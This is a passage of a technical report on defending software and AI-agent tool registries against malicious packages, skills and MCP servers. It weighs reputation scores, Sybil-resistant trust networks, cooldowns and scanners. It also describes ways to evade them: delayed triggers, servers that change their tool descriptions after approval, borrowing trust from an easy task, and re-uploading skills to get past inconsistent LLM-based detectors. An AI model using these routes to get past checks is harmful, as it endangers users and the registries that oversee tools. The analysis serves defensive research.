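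| Facts used | Recall on harder cases | After forgery | Recall on documented attacks | After forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 56% | 56% | 74% | 74% |
| Names and easily faked facts | 60% | 41% | 91% | 11% |
| Names, age and context | 53% | 53% | 90% | 90% |
| Everything except easily faked facts | 61% | 61% | 92% | 92% |
| Everything | 64% | 43% | 92% | 85% |

"Context" includes the package's popularity and the number of other packages with similar names. Li, Ma and colleagues recommend the full version, but leaving out the easily faked facts lowers recall by at most three percentage points and makes the detector immune to this forgery. That immunity is partly due to the test's design, which never changes a package's age or popularity. The researchers acknowledge that the detector remains vulnerable to "account nurturing", in which an attacker lets an account build up a history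 before using it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about patient attackers.

On the harder cases, adding age and context to names slightly reduced recall, from 56% to 53%, but improved the detector's overall score by reducing false alarms. History seems to help mainly by clearing honest packages. *ConfuGuard* (2025) describes an earlier detector that uses publisher and package information this way, including whether the maintainers are well known. Li, Ma and colleagues report that these checks cut its false-alarm rate from 80% to 28%. A patient attacker who becomes a well-known maintainer would benefit from the same leniency. ConfuGuard's developers accept that attackers can get around its signals and aim to make that harder.

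False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real registry, where malware is much rarer than in these datasets. In the harder set, 27% of packages were attacks, and the full detector wrongly flagged 14% of the honest ones. If only 100 of 10,000 packages were malicious, the same error rates would produce 64 correct warnings and 1,386 false ones. This example overstates the problem because the honest packages in this set already looked suspicious, but a registry would still need people to review the warnings.

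### Scoring the contributor

All of these facts describe a package, and a newcomer's first package may have little history, so another approach is to score the person. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues propose this for open-source software in *ARMS* (2025), short for actor reputation metric systems. The paper's subtitle calls the proposal "a vision", and it is not a detector with measured precision and recall. Li, Ma and colleagues also plan to add author-level reputation to defend against account nurturing.

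Any such score would need testing on patient attackers, and the xz case shows that this test could be hard to pass. A score that rewarded accepted contributions and years without incident would have rated Jia Tan highly until February 2024. Nealon's search did pick out Jia Tan, but its limits were chosen in hindsight. A fairer test would set the scoring rule first, then apply it to attackers its designers had not studied, using only what was visible the day before each attack.

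### What a 90-day rule would do

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 uploads a month, 100 of them malicious, and considers refusing all uploads from accounts less than 90 days old. In this invented example, new accounts publish 95 of the malicious uploads and 3,000 of the honest ones. One of the five malicious uploads from older accounts is an update to a popular tool and reaches 100,000 machines. The other 99 malicious uploads reach 180 machines each, the average number of downloads in the PyPI scan.

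| Publisher's account | Malicious uploads | Honest uploads | Machines that malware reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90 days, refused | 95 | 3,000 | 17,100 |
| 90 days or older, accepted | 5 | 6,900 | 100,720 |

The rule blocks 95% of malicious uploads but prevents only 15% of the damage. The chance that an accepted upload is malicious falls from 1% to 0.07%, which helps someone choosing a tool at random. But each remaining attack reaches about 20,000 machines on average, compared with 180 for those the rule blocks.

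It also blocks 32 honest uploads for every malicious one. The registry could review the new accounts' uploads manually instead, but at ten minutes each, the 3,095 reviews would take 516 hours a month.

The burden on newcomers is heaviest when a registry is growing quickly. Xiong and Zhang report that 63% of the listings on ClawHub in June 2026 had appeared in March and April. On 1 May, these tools were no more than about two months old and made up at least 63% of the listings then on ClawHub that remained in June. A 90-day minimum age would have hidden them all. Minimum download counts cause a similar problem. In a random sample of 997 recently updated npm packages, Santos-Grueiro found that 28% had no downloads in the past month.

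### Few incidents, many victims

Downloads are also unevenly spread across real malicious packages. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on the registry from March 2021 until November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times, almost as many as all 219 malicious packages in the three-month scan combined. A minimum-age rule could have delayed its first upload, but by 2022 the package would have passed almost any such rule.

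Attacks on established packages can be far larger. The hijacked npm packages, which included chalk and debug, had over two billion weekly downloads, or about 12 million an hour. If one download in a thousand had fetched a harmful version, the attack would have matched the three-month total of those 219 packages in under three and a half hours.

Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that flags any release from an account that has never published the package before. Each attacker had used an existing publisher's account, so the rule missed all 21 malicious npm releases for which Santos-Grueiro could identify the account, in some cases by inference.

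Even within ClawHavoc, the number of skills an account uploaded was a poor guide to how often they were downloaded. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu. Antiy found that 60 skills from another account, moonshine-100rze, had 14,285 downloads, though they made up only 5% of the skills on Antiy's list. Those 60 skills were still online when Antiy published its report, which may help explain their lead. Either total may include fake downloads. Later attacks on skill users were apparently much larger. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations. Some of these were on servers that build software automatically, which may install the same tool many times.

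A large attack doesn't always need a publisher with a long record, however. In the ShadyPanda campaign, about 93% of installations involved extensions with no documented long wait before the attack. Checking publisher history can therefore stop some large attacks as well as small ones, but the number of blocked uploads doesn't indicate how large the blocked attacks would have been.

### When attackers adapt

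The 90-day rule works in the example because most attackers have new accounts, since they have had no reason to wait. Once the registry enforces the rule, some will wait. If 60 of the 95 attackers with new accounts do so, 65 malicious uploads get through each month. The chance that an accepted upload is malicious returns to 0.93%, almost the original 1%, while the registry still refuses 3,000 honest uploads.

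The limit on uploads would weaken similarly, because an attacker could spread the 1,184 packages over 237 accounts. Running that many accounts takes more work than running 12, but a script can do much of it. Both rules still make attacks somewhat harder, especially for attackers who lose an account and have no spare ready.

A detector trained on past attacks has the same weakness, since the attackers it learned from had little reason to disguise their histories. Signals can also change in meaning even when no one is manipulating them. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple facts about ClawHub skills, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were consistently associated with a skill staying listed. None of the associations held up, and the one for downloads reversed direction when they looked only at older skills. This wasn't a test of malware detection, since owners also remove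 harmless skills. Still, a registry that set a download threshold in March might have found it misleading by July.

ClawHub's response to ClawHavoc relied more on examining the skills themselves. After ClawHub added automated scanning, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. Zhao and colleagues found that only 23 of their 627 malicious skills were still identifiable on the registry in July, and none from the two largest accounts remained. Scanning and removal seem to have dealt with the crude bulk uploads, leaving a smaller number of malicious skills that were harder to recognise.

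A registry can check whether attackers are adapting to a 90-day account age rule by recording how old each account was when it first published malware. If many were just over 90 days old, attackers are probably waiting out the rule. Raising the limit to 120 days might catch attackers who are already waiting, but later ones would know to wait another month.

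## Reputation systems that resist false identities

Age limits treat each account separately, so an attacker can get around them by opening many accounts early. Since the early 2000s, researchers have designed reputation systems that also look at who vouches for whom, so that fake accounts gain little by praising each other. Some also limit how much a trusted account can take before it loses that trust. Their designers mostly had file sharing, online sales and recommendations in mind, where the victim of a betrayal ends up with a bad download or loses the price of a purchase.

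### EigenTrust on four accounts

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) presents a reputation score for networks in which people download files from each other and some deliberately serve fakes. Each account first rates each of the others by subtracting its bad downloads from that account from its good ones. It treats negative results as zero and scales the ratings so they add up to one. The scaling stops an account from gaining influence by giving enormous scores.

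The system then gives more weight to the opinions of accounts that others trust. Since each account's trust depends on everyone else's, the system calculates it in repeated rounds:

new trust in an account = (1 − a) × (trust passed on by everyone who rates it) + a × (its share as a pre-trusted account)

The pre-trusted accounts are a few accounts that the operators already believe to be honest, such as those of the network's designers. The constant a sets how much trust returns to these accounts in each round.

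Suppose A, B and C are honest, M is an attacker, only A is pre-trusted, and a is 0.1. A divides its trust equally between B and C, and B divides its trust equally between A and C. C has had four good downloads from A, four from B and two from M, so it gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of its trust. M has rated nobody, so the system sends M's trust to A.

All the trust starts with A. After one round, A has 0.1, while B and C have 0.45 each. In the second round, C passes a fifth of its trust to M, who receives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.081. After more rounds, the numbers settle at the values in the middle column. M then creates a fake account, N, and the two rate only each other.

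| Account | Trust when M acts alone | Trust when M and N rate each other |
|---|---|---|
| A (pre-trusted) | 0.377 | 0.256 |
| B | 0.276 | 0.187 |
| C | 0.294 | 0.199 |
| M (attacker) | 0.053 | 0.189 |
| N (fake) | – | 0.170 |

M's trust more than triples, and M overtakes B, although C rates B twice as highly. If no trust returned to A in each round, M and N would end up with all the trust, because it would flow in from C and never leave. With the return to A, a ring of a hundred fake accounts would share the same total of about 0.36. To get more, M needs more trust from honest users such as C.

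Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When colluding attackers made up 40% of the network and users chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, much of which came from honest users' mistakes.

Attackers did better when they earned some trust honestly. When they served good files half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. Another group split into "spies", who served only good files, and accomplices, who served only fakes and whom the spies vouched for. The spies never received a bad rating, so they could not be identified from their scores. With this method, 400 good uploads led to 5,000 fake downloads, while attackers who each mixed good and bad files needed more than 1,000 good uploads to cause as many.

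The simulations did not include the strategy best suited to a malicious tool, sending a virus once in every hundred requests. If one user made all hundred requests and noticed the virus, that user's rating of the attacker would still be 99 minus 1, or +98. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this threat. They considered the system useful for networks where people share music and films rather than programs, since someone who receives a fake song has to do little more than download another copy.

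### What Cheng and Friedman ruled out

In the example, M gained by adding a single fake account. A reputation system is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their position by creating fake accounts. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric system is Sybil-proof. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the accounts are, so two accounts that swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores.

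The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose an attacker ranks 60th among 100 accounts. The attacker creates a fake version of every account and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric system scores accounts only by the pattern of ratings, so it must give the copy of the top account the same score as the original, and the attacker now controls an account tied for first place.

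An attacker may not need to copy a large network, which would be conspicuous. The result still holds if the attacker can add only one account, according to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides that draws on a survey chapter, *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011).

A Sybil-proof system therefore has to treat some accounts differently from the start. EigenTrust names pre-trusted accounts, which puts it outside the theorem, but the example shows that this is not enough. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman considers full personalisation necessary, meaning that each user sees scores calculated from their own position in the network.

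Loiseau gives PathRank as an example of a system that resists fake accounts. It ranks accounts by the length of the chain of trust connecting them to a chosen starting account. Fake accounts behind the attacker are always further from the starting account than the attacker is, so they can't bring the attacker closer. This makes PathRank Sybil-proof, which means only that fake accounts don't help. A patient attacker may not need them, because anyone who has earned the starting account's direct trust is already as close as possible.

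### Trust as a limited amount

A capacity network records how much each user is willing to risk on another, rather than giving each account a score. Trust can pass through intermediaries. If Ann would risk $10 on Bob and Bob would risk $10 on Cal, Ann can risk up to $10 on Cal.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates how this limits fake accounts. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, run from honest users to an attacker. The attacker creates four Sybil identities and gives the links among them capacities of 1,000. Any payment from an honest user to these identities must cross one of the two original links, so such payments can total at most 20 at once, and the limit would be the same with four million identities.

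This is because the flow between two groups in a network cannot exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates them, called a cut. ERC-8004 ratings, by contrast, do not limit how much a customer might pay an agent whose score somebody has raised for a few cents.

The limit weakens if honest users give large capacities to strangers, because an attacker can collect them. Bazaar, a design for online marketplaces that Post, Shah and Mislove published in 2011, therefore creates capacity from completed sales. After a satisfactory sale, it increases the capacity of the link between the buyer and the seller by the price. Before a new purchase, Bazaar checks that the links between the two parties can carry the price, and sets that capacity aside. If the buyer reports fraud, Bazaar permanently removes that capacity.

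For example, a seller who completes a hundred honest $5 sales to buyers they haven't sold to before creates links worth $500. If the seller then starts cheating, honest buyers can lose $500 before the links run out. Sales to the seller's own fake buyers would not increase that amount, because those links are all on the attacker's side of the cut.

So an attacker must first do as much honest business as they hope to steal. The honest sales don't cost the attacker $500, as a deposit would, and may even earn a profit that the attacker keeps after the theft.

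### Influence earned by being right

Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter (2007) applies a similar principle to recommendations by giving each new rater almost no influence. Raters gain influence when their ratings improve the system's predictions and lose it when their ratings make the predictions worse.

Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance that someone will like a film, and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 puts it at 90%. The system moves a tenth of the way towards the rater's view, to 63%. It then compares the squared errors of the two original predictions and changes the rater's reputation by a tenth of the difference. If the person likes the film, the rater's reputation rises to 0.115. If not, it falls to 0.055. The rater then loses 0.045 of reputation, which is more than the 0.037 they added to the squared error of the system's prediction.

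Because raters lose at least as much reputation as the damage they do, their total damage cannot exceed the reputation they earned by helping plus the tiny amount they started with. Somebody who gives a thousand useful ratings and then starts lying can at worst cancel out their own help. This guarantee holds against patient attackers, whether they use one account or a group.

In 2009 Resnick and Sami extended the approach to risky dealings between strangers. Each user keeps a balance of trust for every other user and deals with someone only if that person's balance covers the possible loss. Users can also deal through intermediaries who have the necessary balances. But Resnick and Sami proved that in any such system that is safe against Sybil identities, even dealings that are profitable on average will sometimes reduce the total trust available.

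This protection discards some of the information honest users provide. According to a summary from IGERT, a US training programme for doctoral researchers, any recommendation system that resists n shills (raters who try to mislead it) must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. The loss grows slowly, so preparing for a million shills discards only twice as much as preparing for a thousand. But it affects every honest newcomer, whether or not any shills appear.

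Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, argues for guarantees of this kind. He compares the field to early cryptography, with "a patchwork of ad hoc techniques" and little formal understanding of their security. He proposes a system whose guarantee he proves under very pessimistic assumptions.

All these guarantees depend on measuring help and harm in the same unit. A prediction error can cancel out an earlier improvement in prediction, and a fraudulent $5 sale can cancel out an honest one. It is much less clear how many correctly converted documents would make up for a stolen password.

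### AgentValve

AgentValve, published in October 2026, applies Bazaar's approach to AI agents that pay each other for services. It has no central operator. A program on a blockchain records the links, checks each payment and updates the capacities.

The network starts with a few accounts, called TrustRoots, that its designers assume are honest. A new seller pays a fee it can never recover, and in return a TrustRoot extends it a link with a capacity equal to the fee. Splitting a $10 fee among ten fake sellers would therefore buy ten $1 links instead of one $10 link.

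To make a purchase, an agent finds one or more chains of links to the seller with enough capacity to cover the price. AgentValve transfers the money and temporarily reserves that capacity on every link in the chains. The buyer's feedback determines what happens next.

| Buyer's feedback | Reserved capacity | Direct link from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by the price |
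| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | Unchanged |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | No new capacity |

At any moment, the payments that honest buyers could lose cannot exceed the capacity of the links from honest accounts to the attacker's accounts. Negative feedback prevents the capacity used in one fraud from supporting another, but it does not refund the buyer.

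Zhang and colleagues tested this limit on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. They chose five parts of the network to play the attacker and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. They compared AgentValve with two simple scores, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on the value of the rated sales. With 10,000 identities, both simple scores authorised 10,000 times as much money as with one, while the amount authorised under AgentValve did not change.

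This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The researchers also held the capacity of the honest users' links fixed, which is fair for testing fake accounts, but a patient attacker would spend time increasing that capacity.

The limit can rise quickly. Positive feedback on a job adds the job's price to the limit, so a job priced at the limit will double it. The table starts with a $10 entry fee and assumes that every buyer is satisfied and that the honest users are well enough connected to use all the capacity.

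| Honest jobs completed | Limit after $10 jobs | Limit after the largest possible jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 5 | $60 | $320 |
| 10 | $110 | $10,240 |

The attacker is also paid for the honest jobs. Zhang and colleagues state that the limit describes only the current risk, doesn't cap total losses over time, and rises with positive feedback. A marketplace could slow that rise, for example by adding only a tenth of each price to the limit, but this would hold back honest sellers too.

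The design also relies on buyers noticing fraud before the deadline. If they don't, the capacity becomes available again and the attacker can repeat the theft. A longer deadline gives buyers more time but ties up capacity that honest sellers need.

Malicious buyers can also do damage. A buyer can pay an honest seller and then leave negative feedback, which destroys capacity on every link in the chain between them. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of chains. With a cap of six links, each dollar an attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $5 of capacity between honest accounts. A buyer can also keep others from using capacity by reserving it, letting the deadline pass and reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

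A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, and feedback costs extra. Refusals of honest users' payments may matter more than these fees. On the Ethereum network, AgentValve approved only 50% of the sample payments under the most generous settings tested. Another 44% were larger than the links could carry by any route. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 accounts, it approved all the sample payments. A young marketplace, where users know least about each other, would therefore have to turn away many honest purchases.

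### Trust borrowed from another task

Capacity networks pass trust from one account to another. A reputation system can also pass trust from one task to another, which helps when an agent has done few jobs of the kind now needed. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies how an attacker could exploit this transfer between tasks.

They used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The best agent differed from app to app, so a separate score for each skill chose better agents than one overall score. But separate scores leave less evidence for each skill. Xia and Wang therefore let related skills lend each other evidence. For two skills, the formula is

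trust on the target task = (n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ is the number of times the agent has tried the target task, and s₁ is its average score on that task. The values n₂ and s₂ are the same measures for the related task, and β sets how much that record counts. With β at 0.1, ten attempts at the related task carry as much weight as one attempt at the target task.

If an agent has never tried the target task, n₁ is zero and the formula reduces to βn₂s₂ / βn₂, which equals s₂. Its trust score for the target task is then its score on the related one, however small β is and however few related tasks it has done. One perfect result on an easy related task gives it a perfect trust score for a task it has never performed.

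Xia and Wang tested whether an attacker could use a reputation earned on an easy task, note-taking, to win phone tasks. An attacker with perfect note-taking results and no phone experience won all the phone tasks. Their measure of harm, the gap in true ability between the chosen agent and the best one available, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the note-taking record among several Sybil identities worked just as well, since each needed only one success.

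Limiting the amount of borrowed evidence did not help, because the amount had already cancelled out. Measuring how closely the two skills were related did not help either, because honest agents who were good at one tended to be good at the other.

Part of the problem is this particular formula, in which a score based on one result counts as much as a score based on a thousand. Suppose the system instead started every agent with five imaginary attempts at the target task, averaging 0.5. One perfect result in note-taking would then raise an agent's trust on phone tasks only to about 0.51, and the agent would need more than 75 such results to pass 0.8. That would stop the instant attack, but not an attacker willing to do 76 easy jobs.

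The defence that worked in the study ignored evidence from other tasks until an agent had tried the target task at least once. The attacker could get around this rule by failing one phone task on purpose and then completing 64 note-taking tasks. After two deliberate failures, 64 were no longer enough. Xia and Wang consider 64 tasks a lot of work for an attacker, but a program could probably complete that many easy tasks quickly.

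The attackers in this study were incompetent at the target task, which makes the rule look stronger than it would be against a malicious tool. A tool that steals passwords can also do its task well. It would pass the rule with one genuine success, and AppWorld's automatic checks would record that success without testing for theft.

Registries that show a publisher's whole record beside each of its tools also carry trust between tasks, but more crudely. A registry could apply Xia and Wang's rule by leaving a publisher's other tools out of a new tool's record until the new tool has some history of its own. It could also separate tools by what they can access, so that ten years of publishing colour themes would count for little when the publisher releases a password manager.

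### What to count for a tool

To use a capacity network, a tool registry would need links between its users and publishers. A registry like ClawHub has little to build them from, since most of its listings have neither stars nor comments. It could start more simply by limiting each publisher's exposure and raising the limit as the publisher's record grows, but it would have to decide what counts toward that record.

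Installs are the easiest unit for setting a limit. A registry might allow a new publisher's tool on 100 machines and an older publisher's on 10,000. It would need a reliable count of current installations, which a download total does not provide. The limit would reduce the number of victims in a broad attack, but it would count an empty test machine the same as a bank's server, and it would not stop an attacker with a single target.

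Counting permissions would account for what a tool can reach. The registry could assign points for reading files, sending data and running commands, then multiply a tool's points by its installs. But adding up points can understate the risk of tools used together. A tool that can read private files but not send data is fairly safe, and so is one that can send data but can't read anything private. Together they can leak the private files, even if they come from different publishers, because an agent can carry text from one tool to another. This happened when Errico and colleagues' feedback tool asked for the user's configuration files.

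Secrets such as passwords and access keys are closer to what an attacker wants, and some have a dollar limit on what a thief can take. If an agent gives a tool a payment card with a $50 limit, a thief can spend at most $50. A stolen access key with a monthly budget of $20 costs the user at most $20 a month until someone cancels it. A database password has no such limit. It might open a list of recipes or a million medical records, and the registry has no way to check which. The user could estimate the password's value, but the estimate may be too low because one password often gives access to others.

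AgentValve also can't safely reuse capacity as soon as a job ends if the tool has seen a secret. Once a buyer is satisfied with a $5 service, the risk on that payment is over and AgentValve can safely release the $5. But a tool that has read a password may have kept a copy, so the risk continues after the job is done. If an agent shows a tool a different key each week for ten weeks and releases the reservation after each job, the recorded exposure will never exceed one key, even though the publisher may have ten. The capacity should stay reserved until the user changes the key, and few people do that after every successful job.

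Theft that users don't notice makes this worse, because the victims still leave good reviews, which raise the limit. Under AgentValve's rules, good reviews of Urban VPN's extension would have kept raising its publisher's limit while the extension stole users' conversations. A registry could refuse to raise limits based on ratings alone and require an inspection above a certain size, but the limit would then depend on the inspectors rather than the network of trust.

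A capacity limit also belongs to an account, so whoever takes over the account gets the whole limit at once. In network terms, the honest account moves to the attacker's side of the cut, and every link that honest users had extended to it adds to what they could lose. The guarantee still caps their losses, but the cap can jump from $20 to $20,000. When a thief took over Josh Junon's npm account, any limit based on his packages' record would have been among the highest on the registry.

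## Checks on updates, delays and removal

The harmful versions published from Josh Junon's npm account were available for only hours, so anyone who waited a day before updating avoided them, whether or not they trusted Junon. Delay is one of several safeguards that don't rely on the publisher's track record. Others check the update itself, restrict what a tool can do, or remove the tool after an attack.

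### Approval tied to one version

When a user approves a tool, the program that runs the agent can store a hash of the tool's files and a hash of the description the agent reads. It then recomputes both before each use and asks for approval again if either has changed. According to *ETDI*, MCP clients typically skip this check and recognise an approved tool by its name or by an earlier approval in the same session.

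Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had this weakness until July 2025. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how someone with access to a shared project could add an MCP server with a harmless start command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with one that gave remote control of the colleague's machine. Cursor tied the approval to the server's name, so each time the colleague opened the project, it ran the new command without asking. Since version 1.3, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new prompt.

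That fix covers the configuration but not the program it starts. If the configuration specifies the latest version of a server, it doesn't change when the publisher releases a malicious version. Cursor would also have to hash the downloaded package.

A client never receives a remote server's code, so it can hash only the description. Checking that hash would have exposed Deadbugz, whose server changed its descriptions after three calls. But *MCP-38* lists a variant in which the server's code gains a backdoor while the tool's interface stays the same. A remote version of postmark-mcp could have added its hidden recipient without changing any text the agent reads.

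A skill's files can also stay the same while the code it runs changes. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in January 2026, in which a Python script names a package it needs but not a version. When the user approves the skill, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script downloads it the next time it runs. Li and colleagues note that an author can prevent this with almost no effort by specifying the version. But a patient attacker who writes the skill has no reason to do so, so the program running the agent would have to refuse skills that don't specify versions.

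Stricter approval also means more prompts. An agent with 20 tools that each update weekly would ask its user for approval about 1,000 times a year. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

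The testers may have been less careful than usual because the projects were not their own. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing prompts with an automated check. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which fits the same pattern.

An attacker can exploit this by releasing often. Somebody who had used postmark-mcp from its first day could have approved fifteen harmless versions before the harmful one. A client could reduce prompts by asking only when an update adds a permission, contacts a new server or changes the description, but the line that copied users' mail did none of these things, so the client would not have asked about it.

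### What a seven-day wait catches

A cooldown blocks installation of a new release until it has been public for a set time. The package manager checks when each version was published, ignores those that are too new, and installs the newest of the rest.

In November 2025, William Woodruff examined ten well-known attacks on software packages from the previous two years. Andrew Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that in eight of them the attacker had less than a week to do damage. Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) recounts Woodruff's conclusion that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

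Santos-Grueiro found an even stronger effect for stolen logins. The study covered 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. Tassio (2026) combined npm's detection times with download counts and recommends waiting eight days.

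Package managers adopted cooldowns quickly. According to *package managers need to cool down*, pnpm and Yarn added a minimum release age in September 2025, Bun in October, pip in January 2026, npm in February and Ruby's Bundler in June. Users were slower to adopt cooldowns when they had to switch them on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater. Only 135 of them adopted Dependabot's cooldown in the first ten months, usually setting it to seven days. Dependabot has since introduced a default cooldown of three days.

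These results come mostly from thefts. Attackers who own the account tend to last longer.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Effect of a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 (stolen account) | About 4 hours | Avoids it |
| chalk and debug (stolen account) | Hours | Avoids it |
| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | Leaves about one day of exposure |
| xz Utils | 33 days | Misses it |
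| event-stream | More than 2 months | Misses it |
| iRecorder | Up to 9 months | Misses it |
| Clean Master | More than a year | Misses it |

A developer's survey of 21 widely reported incidents, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of them, helped a little in two, and done nothing in eight. Several of the eight did not involve a malicious package, but xz and event-stream did.

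Cooldowns work best against attacks through stolen accounts, which a publisher's reputation does least to prevent. A patient attacker can respond by adding a date check that keeps the code harmless for the first eight days. In the earlier example, with a $45,000 gain and a yearly discount rate of 0.5, an extra week of waiting costs the attacker about $430.

Some cooldowns are easier to get around. pnpm's default one-day wait allows a newer release if no suitable version is old enough, so it would not have held back postmark-mcp on its first day. For one type of package, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code change rather than the release. A publisher can make the change 100 days before releasing it and pass a seven-day check the day after release. Cooldowns also don't protect against changes to remote servers, which can happen without a release.

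### If everyone waits

Cal Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns rely on "the pain and suffering of others", because somebody has to install the bad version and get hacked before everyone else's wait is over. Paterson adds that if all users waited, the attack would just come to light a week later.

Woodruff replied that most detection doesn't depend on victims. Security companies scan new releases because they make money from finding malware first, and some people will always install them immediately. Datadog Security Labs found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

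This is a good answer for malware that a scanner can recognise. It is less convincing for the xz backdoor, which Andres Freund discovered because he was running the compromised release. If every test system had waited a week, he would probably have noticed the slow logins a week later. Even with cooldowns, some machines therefore need to install new releases at once, preferably ones with nothing worth stealing.

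Paterson prefers an upload queue, where the registry holds each release for scanning and public review before distributing it. The registry would also notify the project's maintainers, which could alert the owner of a stolen account. The notification wouldn't help if the attacker is the only maintainer. *package managers need to cool down* describes a small version of the queue on gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, which can hold new releases for 48 hours.

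Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit the old version. A reader of Brockmeier's article, farnz, argues that the danger depends on how quickly attackers reach a given site. If they try 1% of sites each day, there is about a 7% chance that they will try a site that waits a week, but they may try a valuable target on the first day.

Dependabot lets security updates skip the delay. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a published security warning. A patient attacker could exploit either exception by reporting a real flaw in their own tool and hiding malicious code in the fix. The report would draw attention to that release, which may deter some attackers. A registry could let urgent fixes skip the delay but still require a scan.

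### How well scanners agree

A cooldown gives scanners time to work, so its value depends on what they find. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills in June 2026. The last column covers the 206 skills that the registry's automated reviewer judged malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | All skills flagged | "Malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
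| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines | 7.8% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the powers a skill asks for | 48.7% | 6.8% |

More than half of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 82% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged the same skill in 0.69% of cases. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners being designed to detect different things. SkillSpector flags skills that could do a lot of damage, including legitimate ones, while VirusTotal mainly detects known malware.

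These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the registry's reviewer is a language model that receives the scanners' results, so its verdicts are not an independent standard. The reviewer also reached 50 of its 206 "malicious" verdicts without a flag from any scanner, using facts such as the skill's origin.

### False alarms and misses

In November 2026, Yang, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy more directly in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, after checking by hand the labels of the skills collected from real registries. For detectors that can use different language models, the table shows the best overall result.

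| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's built-in rules | 92.6% | 0% |

No registry in the study used skill-vetter, the best of the six detectors. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic examples that researchers had written, and the detectors tended to do worse on real ones.

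Even skill-vetter would raise mostly false alarms on routine updates, because nearly all of them are legitimate. If 10 of 10,000 updates were malicious, it would catch about nine of them and also flag about 630 legitimate ones.

Detectors that use a language model often detect the harmful part of a skill but still let the skill through. Yang and colleagues attribute between 64% and 90% of these detectors' misses to rating a finding too low or dismissing it on review. One detector, skill-vetter, had 177 misses across three language models. In 92 of them, it detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's own files contained no code to carry them out. Some of those instructions told the user to run a script from elsewhere.

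The verdicts can also change by chance. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on one set of real skills, its verdicts were inconsistent for 64% of the skills. An attacker whose skill fails might pass by uploading it again. Attackers can also test their skills in private, since all six detectors are open source. The cheapest setting of skill-vetter costs about a tenth of a cent per skill, so registries can afford to scan every update and attackers can afford to test every draft.

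### Code that is not there yet

A scanner that reads the code can find a delayed trigger, as Socket did with the NuGet packages. With a remote server, the scanner can't read the code and can only observe what the tool does. Ten test calls would have caught Deadbugz, but its author could just as easily have set the trigger to a thousand calls.

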